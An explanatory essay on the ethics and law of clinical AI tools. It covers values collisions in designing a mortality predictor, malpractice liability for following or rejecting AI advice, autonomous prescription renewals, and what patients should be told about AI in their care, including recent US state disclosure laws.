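The ethics interviews build on a method that Cagliero, Deuitch, Shah, Feudtner and Char published in 2023. They studied a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that clinicians can offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient would want if too ill to decide. Researchers using the method first identify everyone the tool affects and what each group wants from it. They then ask how each group would make the decisions that the tool's designers face. They expect ethical problems where the groups disagree, and they call such a disagreement a "values collision".

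Researchers interviewed 17 designers, clinicians, administrators and patients and found five disagreements. Four were about how to introduce the prediction into end-of-life care, who should receive it, how to weigh its benefits against its harms, and how far to protect early research from outside pressure such as news coverage. The fifth was about whether the designers had a fiduciary relationship with patients and clinicians. If they did, they would owe those people loyalty and could not treat the tool's effects as purely the hospital's business. The researchers did not settle this question.

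Char quotes an interview participant who had been asked whether the model could identify patients with 24 hours or less to live. The hospital could then keep those patients under observation ("Obs") without formally admitting them, and "if they die in Obs, they don't count as a death". The participant was disgusted. A model built to start conversations could have been used to improve a hospital's death statistics without helping anyone. The pipeline paper also lists this misuse.

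The designers responded by looking at other ways to fit the prediction into care. They also made clear that they had evaluated it only for identifying patients who needed advance care planning. That makes misuse easier to recognise, although somebody still needs the authority to stop it. Their third priority was to shield the research from scrutiny until they had finished studying its outcomes. This protects unfinished work from misleading headlines, but it is harder to reconcile with accountability because it delays outside criticism.

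The study covers one tool and doesn't show that the changes prevented any harm. Char's slides leave it to future work to determine whether such recommendations lead to action and help patients. The gap in responsibility is probably common, though. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in end-of-life care, lists questions that are usually neglected in mortality models, including who acts on an alert and who is responsible for a false positive.

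### What malpractice law rewards

Regardless of whom a hospital lists as owners, a patient suing for malpractice in the United States generally has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonable clinician in the same field would have done, and that this caused an injury. In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen sorted possible cases of AI advice by whether the advice was right, whether it matched standard care and whether the physician followed it.

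Suppose a doctor must choose between the standard dose of a drug and double that dose. One will help the patient and the other will cause an injury.

| The tool's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, and right | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard dose, but wrong | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Double dose, and right | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
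| Double dose, but wrong | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

A doctor who always gives the standard dose is never liable in this table, whatever the software recommends. But the tool is most valuable in the third row, where it improves on usual practice. A doctor who ignores it there injures the patient but faces no legal risk, while one who follows unusual advice risks liability each time. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use these tools mainly to confirm what they already planned. This would limit both the excessive reliance that Char, Shah and Magnus feared in 2018 and the improvement in care that they hoped for.

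Real cases are less clear-cut, because doctors deal in probabilities and the standard of care changes. Following a well-tested tool may become good practice. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, suggests that physicians may be favoured in malpractice cases if they follow rigorously validated systems.

Courts have had few chances to decide who is responsible. Stacey Kusterbeck reports on a study of 51 malpractice cases over injuries involving AI or other software. Most concerned defective or malfunctioning software, including software that hospitals had failed to update. In other cases, patients alleged that physicians had used software negligently in making decisions, and some argued that the physician should have ignored a wrong recommendation. One of the researchers said that courts did not seem to be treating AI as exceptional.

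*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black Box AI Era* (2024) argues that traditional ideas of human fault fit cases involving black-box AI poorly and that patients will struggle to gather evidence. To prove negligence, a patient has to identify something a person should have done differently. If nobody can explain why the software misread a scan, it is hard to show that a careful doctor would have noticed the error or that a careful developer would have prevented it.

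The table also applies only when a clinician sees advice and weighs it. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello uses a teaching case about a nurse whose hospital has a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk reaches 25%. Nurses used to screen patients themselves at the start of each shift. If the tool puts a septic patient's risk at 20%, the nurse gets no alert and has no advice to accept or reject. The decision that mattered in that case was setting the threshold at 25%, which somebody did long before the patient arrived.

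### Can the clinician catch the mistake?

Leaving liability with clinicians makes more sense if they can catch a tool's errors. The physicians in the Swedish ECG study left about two in five of the software's errors uncorrected, and biased predictions misled clinicians in the Michigan experiment.

However, doctors do not always defer to algorithms. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised study using written cases, physicians said whether they would recommend advance care planning or palliative care before and after seeing a model's prediction. They initially recommended planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. The prediction changed 1.3% of the planning recommendations and 0.7% of the palliative care recommendations.

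This is some evidence against the fear that doctors will defer to any number on a screen. It doesn't show that they can tell good predictions from bad ones, since they left nearly all their decisions unchanged. The physicians may also have felt surer about offering a conversation than they would about an unfamiliar diagnosis. Deference seems to depend heavily on the task, so a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors needs to measure how often they catch them with each tool.

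Without such evidence, human oversight can protect the maker more than the patient. JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, warns that a person with ordinary cognitive limits can become "the liability sponge for systemic defects". It also describes a formula that courts often use to judge negligence. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

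where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Under the formula, blame could shift from the clinician to the tool's maker. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool's errors would injure one patient in 1,000, at a loss of $500,000 each, or an expected $500 per patient. If a human check costs $100 per patient and catches every error, leaving it out is negligent. If busy staff catch only one error in ten, the check prevents just $50 of harm per patient and isn't worth its cost. A maker who could remove the fault for $20 per patient would then be the obvious party to blame, even though the clinician saw the result last.

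### Prescriptions without a prescriber

In Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescription renewals, software makes a decision that a clinician normally would. No physician is there to follow or reject its advice, so half of the malpractice table no longer applies. If a renewal injures a patient, a court has no prescriber's judgement to compare with the standard of care. Duffourc and Giovanniello (2024) note more generally that the rules for medical practice and malpractice were not designed for nonhuman doctors. A claim would have to concern the product, the people who chose to deploy it, or a promise by its maker to accept liability, as IDx made for its retinal test.

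*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* notes that when clinicians no longer review each result, a system can repeat an error at scale. For example, renewing a drug that was safe last year can be dangerous if the patient's kidneys have since weakened. A doctor who forgets to check makes that mistake with one patient. If software handling 10,000 renewals ignored kidney tests, and 1% of the patients had developed kidney trouble, it could make the same mistake 100 times before anyone noticed. But a single correction to the software could fix the problem for every later patient, which is rarely possible with forgetful doctors. Someone has to look for these repeated errors, and under Abràmoff's rule the maker has the strongest financial reason to do so.

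### Shared responsibility

Dividing responsibility among many people can leave an injured patient with nobody to hold to account. The developer can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can blame the doctor's judgement, and the doctor can blame the software. AIhub describes this as an accountability vacuum. No single party controls every step leading to the harm, autonomous systems can act faster than people can intervene, and existing law assumes a sequence of human decisions.

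Stanford's own arrangements are open to a version of this objection. According to *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026), Stanford's chief information and digital officer likes to point out that it has no chief AI officer, because making AI work is "not one person's job". Senior executives sit on the governing committees, which probably makes them take the decisions more seriously. But a committee's approval doesn't establish whose mistake caused a patient's injury, or who should pay for it.

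Some legal scholars would make the maker, the hospital and the physician jointly liable. In the usual form of joint liability, a patient who won $900,000 could collect the whole sum from any one of them. That party could then recover the others' shares. For example, the maker might owe $500,000, the hospital $300,000 and the physician's insurer $100,000. The patient would not have to find out whether the fault lay in the training data, the alert threshold or the doctor's reading of the result. The three parties, who know far more about the tool than the patient does, could agree on their shares before the tool goes into use.

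Joint liability would also cover cases that Abràmoff's rule leaves out, such as a hospital using the retinal test as a general eye examination. Its main drawback is that physicians could have to pay for errors they could not realistically have caught, or patients could sue whichever party has the most money. A maker with enough bargaining power could also use a contract to pass its share of the liability back to the hospital. Europe has not supplied a model for these cases. *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black Box AI Era* urged Americans to learn from the European Union's new approach to AI injuries, but the EU has since withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, AIhub reports.

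## What should patients be told, and does telling them protect trust?

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to care after being told the facts that lawyers call "material". Under American case law, a fact is material if the physician knows, or should know, that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant when deciding whether to accept a recommended procedure (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025, *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*). This would include a 2% chance that an operation will damage a nerve, but not the name of the textbook the surgeon learned from.

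It is hard to say which of these AI advice resembles more. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) noted that doctors don't usually mention automatic ECG readers or risk scores, even though these affect treatment. They asked whether AI tools should be any different. One reason to think so is that many patients seem to see AI differently. In the surveys they cite, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. Between 70% and 80% had low expectations that it would improve important aspects of their care, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

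These answers don't quite meet the legal test, which concerns a decision to accept or refuse care, because someone can dislike a doctor relying on AI and still have the scan. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils in one hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. Members supported informing all patients about AI more strongly (an average of 4.48 on a five-point scale) than letting patients opt out (3.33, close to neutral). The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white.

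Other patients don't much care to know. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't concern the customer. But another wanted to be told if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Char had noticed some wariness years earlier. In 2018 Vesely asked him whether patients would trust a doctor more or less for having computer support. Char answered that some people might have seen it positively eighteen months before, but that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent, had made the public more aware of the possible downsides. This was his impression, which the later surveys can't confirm because they don't show what people thought before the scandal.

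### Ask, tell or neither

A hospital can ask for a patient's permission to use a tool, tell the patient about it, or do neither. Mello, Char and Xu base the choice on two factors, which Mello breaks down further in slides for a talk on liability. The first is the risk of physical harm, which depends on how risky the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the injury could be. The second is whether patients have a real chance to act on the information, by opting out or changing their behaviour in ways that benefit them.

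They reject disclosing every tool. According to the Greenwall Foundation, which supports work in bioethics, they consider this impractical and not always good for patients, since it could overwhelm them and erode trust. In *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, Ellertson and Sharp (2025) imagine a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitiser supplier, and doubt that anyone needs a label on each bottle saying so. Spector-Bagdady and London note that consent forms are already so long that patients rarely read them. Adding trivial disclosures makes the important ones easier to miss.

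One tool for which Mello, Char and Xu drafted a sample consent form is the ambient scribe, software that listens to an appointment and writes the doctor's notes. Patients can easily refuse it, because the doctor can write the notes instead. Mello's slides also list what a good disclosure contains:

- the fact that staff are using an AI tool, and what it does
- the basics of how it works, including the clinician's part
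- why the organisation believes it improves care
- how the organisation monitors its performance, including in subgroups of patients
- any choice the patient has about its use

The three applications that follow are illustrations, not rulings by Mello, Char and Xu. The first is the sepsis alert from Mello's teaching case. An error could kill, so the risk of harm is high, but a feverish patient on a ward can't do much after learning that software is scanning the record. That points towards a general notice from the hospital instead of a bedside conversation. But the patient in the teaching case had unusual vital signs to begin with, and the tool missed his sepsis. If his family had known that the software could miss such patients, they might have reported a change sooner. So how much a patient can do with a disclosure depends partly on what the hospital puts in it.

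The software that estimates coronary calcium from chest scans is an easier case. A missed or neglected result could lead to a heart attack, and Stanford's reviewers could not determine which doctor would follow it up. Telling patients about the score is clearly worthwhile because they can then take it to a family doctor.

The mortality predictor is harder to classify because its risk depends on how clinicians use it. If it only prompts a conversation about future care, a wrong prediction does little physical harm, and a patient who is told what prompted the conversation can question the prediction or decline to talk. If doctors start using the same prediction to decide who gets intensive care, the possible harm is much greater, and a brief mention would no longer be enough. A hospital would therefore need to set a disclosure policy for each use of a model and revisit it when the use changes.

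Mello, Char and Xu limited their advice to tools with human oversight because autonomous AI in health care "is rare" (quoted in Stanford Health Policy's summary, 2025). Six months later Utah announced its prescription pilot, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check the software's decisions at first, but it is eventually meant to work without them. The two factors could still guide disclosure there, though the notice could no longer include the reassurance that a clinician makes the final decision.

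Mello, Char and Xu want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it, even when a hospital doesn't have to tell patients about a particular tool at the point of care. Stein and colleagues go a little further. They propose a written public notice for low-risk tools, a simple yes or no from the patient for intermediate-risk ones such as scribes, and full informed consent for high-risk ones. Every tool gets at least a notice because some patients value knowing about a tool even when they can't refuse it.

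The law professor Sara Gerke proposes a different scale in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), under which physicians owe more explanation the more AI influences a treatment decision. By that measure, a sepsis alert would call for a lot of explanation, even if the patient could do little with it. Gerke was describing an ethical duty, and she thinks current consent law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases, with exceptions such as when a patient asks directly or AI's role is material to the decision.

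### Patients on the review panel

Char and Mello have tried to give patients a say before a tool reaches the ward. Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* describes their $1 million award from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder. The project extends the ethics review in Stanford's FURM assessment and will produce a playbook for other health systems and a simulation called FairFlow, which estimates how a tool's benefits would be distributed in a particular setting.

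FairFlow addresses a kind of bias that accuracy tests miss. Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients in each of two neighbourhoods as needing a follow-up scan. Ninety come in from one neighbourhood but only 50 from the other, because fewer people there can take time off work. The model is equally accurate for both groups but benefits one far more. Char said the team would identify such groups and measure the differences in their outcomes, so that hospitals can reduce the bias before they start using a model.

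The project also relies on a panel of patients. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, ten volunteers joined in autumn 2024 from Stanford Health Care's existing programme for patients and families. They received training in the basics of AI, and the project pays them for their time. For each tool, four of them read a plain-English explanation and discuss possible ethical problems on a moderated video call. Every panel member can then suggest changes to the draft ethics report.

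The first published results are encouraging but limited. In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) conclude that involving patients is feasible and valuable, based on their experience, which includes serving as patient representatives. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that the panel has 14 members and quotes Mello's view that they give useful advice without slowing the assessments down. A tool's developers may never have seen the clinical routines around it, but people who have spent a lot of time in the hospital can point out problems in those routines.

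This judgement comes from people who run or belong to the panel. A stronger test would compare ethics reports written with and without patients, and check which problems turned up after deployment. Volunteers from a hospital's own partnership programme may also trust that hospital more than most patients do.

### Is there a duty to tell?

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that clinicians who use decision-support software do no wrong by not telling patients. The argument covers only locked tools that advise a clinician, and it leaves open whether telling patients might still be wise.

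Hatherley borrows Glenn Cohen's comparison of AI tools to the half-remembered lectures, journal articles and last 30 patients that doctors also draw on. Nobody expects doctors to list these influences. Stein and colleagues reply that AI tools are different because clinicians can't readily explain them, the evidence that they help patients is inconsistent, and they usually prompt an action rather than just inform. They also tend to appear on the screen unrequested. The reply is convincing for an unrequested alert, but weaker for a well-tested calculator that a doctor chooses to open.

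Hatherley also does not think that surveys can establish a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would not be obliged to reveal their sexuality. Hatherley adds that it is irrational to avoid an algorithm that performs better than people, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it. That last point holds only if the tool is good. Physicians in the Swedish ECG study left many of the software's errors uncorrected, so a patient about to start blood thinners because of such a reading would have a rational reason to ask who had checked it.

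Some ethicists argue that patients should be told about AI because they have a right to refuse any care that involves it. Hatherley objects that hospitals would then have to maintain a second, AI-free set of scanners and ECG machines. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* takes the middle position that patients have strong claims over their bodies and health information, but weaker ones over the tools a clinician thinks with. On that view, a patient's refusal to let an outside company process their records is easier to defend than a refusal to let the doctor consult any software.

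A tool's recommendations can also reflect values the patient doesn't share. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, gave priority to treatments likely to extend life over those likely to preserve its quality. Hatherley argues that the doctor should know this and discuss the options properly. That seems right. A patient who would give up some months of life for a better quality of life needs to hear about the trade-off, and telling them only that AI was used doesn't explain it.

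Hatherley's most serious worry is that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to shield themselves, treating a notice as proof that they have done their duty. Hospitals may also have their own reasons to disclose. Mello's slides include, among the arguments for telling patients, that the use of AI will come out in litigation. Clinicians are often reluctant. Those in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* were much less supportive of notifying patients than patients in other research have been. They pointed out that they still make the decisions and answer for the results, and they expected notification to add paperwork.

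### Unproven tools and black boxes

Spector-Bagdady and London also worry about consent being used as a shield. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as it does for surgery, but they argue that it can't excuse using a tool that lacks evidence. They contrast a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, which a patient can decline, with a sepsis alert in the medical record, from which neither patient nor clinician can usually opt out. Both tools need good evidence of safety, effectiveness and fairness before it makes sense to ask whether the patient should have a choice.

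This is compatible with the framework of Mello, Char and Xu, as long as hospitals don't assume that a signed consent form makes a high risk of harm acceptable. Mello's list includes telling patients why the hospital believes a tool improves care, and a hospital that can't do that probably shouldn't be using the tool.

A more radical objection is that a black box makes proper consent impossible. Hackstadt, a student ethics intern at Santa Clara University, argues in the 2026 essay *Beyond Explainability* that a clinician who justifies treatment with such a model can't explain how it reached its prediction, so the patient's consent is not fully informed. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* offers a way to answer this by separating three questions: whether the patient consents to the treatment, whether AI's role is material to the decision,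 and whether personal data is used lawfully.

Suppose an opaque model estimates a patient's risk of dying in an operation at 4%. The patient can understand the operation, the alternatives and what a 4% risk means without knowing how the model produced the figure, much as patients consent to anaesthesia that nobody can fully explain. But the patient does need to know how far to trust the figure. If nobody has tested the model on similar patients, the surgeon should say so or leave the figure out. The objection is therefore strongest when an untested prediction is the main reason for the treatment, and in that case it is close to Spector-Bagdady and London's objection.

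### What state laws require

American states have not waited for ethicists to agree. Lattof (2026), in *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)*, counted 15 bills on AI and health in 2023 and 168 in 2025. Several of the resulting rules require disclosure:

| State | In force from | What clinicians must do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (SB 1188) | September 2025 | Tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis |
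| Texas (HB 149) | January 2026 | Give a plain-language notice by the date of first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| Louisiana (Act 649) | August 2026 | Say so aloud before recording an appointment for AI transcription |

The dates and the Louisiana rule come from Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's summary. California also has a disclosure rule for AI-generated clinical communications, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI, according to PYMNTS. Some states go further and require consent. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan report in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) that Maine passed a law in April 2026 requiring mental health professionals to get consent before using AI recording tools. From January 2027, Arizona will require documented informed consent for behavioural health services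 that involve AI.

The Texas rules don't depend on how risky a tool is or what the patient can do about it. If ECG-reading software counts as AI, a Texas doctor who uses it for diagnosis must now tell the patient, though doctors have used such software for decades without mentioning it.

The second Texas law is also unclear about which tools it covers. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) applies the duty whenever a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", but the required notice is that the person "is interacting with" an AI system. That wording fits a chatbot better than a sepsis alert, which patients hardly interact with. Phelps Dunbar reads the law as covering AI used in treatment, while the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes it as covering care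 in which the patient interacts with AI. Patients can't sue to settle which reading is right, because only the state attorney general can sue, and a provider first has 60 days to correct a violation.

### Whether disclosure builds trust

Mello's slides list two competing predictions, that disclosure might create distrust and that candour engenders trust. The surveys can't show which is right, because they record what people say they want, and a person can sincerely want to be told but trust the doctor less afterwards. Stein and colleagues used hypothetical scenarios and open questions, so they did not measure what happens when patients learn that AI has shaped their own care. Hatherley observed in 2024 that researchers had found aversion to algorithms, but not yet to doctors who use them.

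A useful experiment would be to tell randomly chosen patients about a tool their clinic already uses, then compare their trust in the doctor and acceptance of treatment with those of patients who weren't told. This comparison would miss part of the case for candour, that patients may feel deceived if they find out later. To measure that, researchers would also have to follow patients who discovered the tool themselves, from a bill, a news story or a lawsuit.
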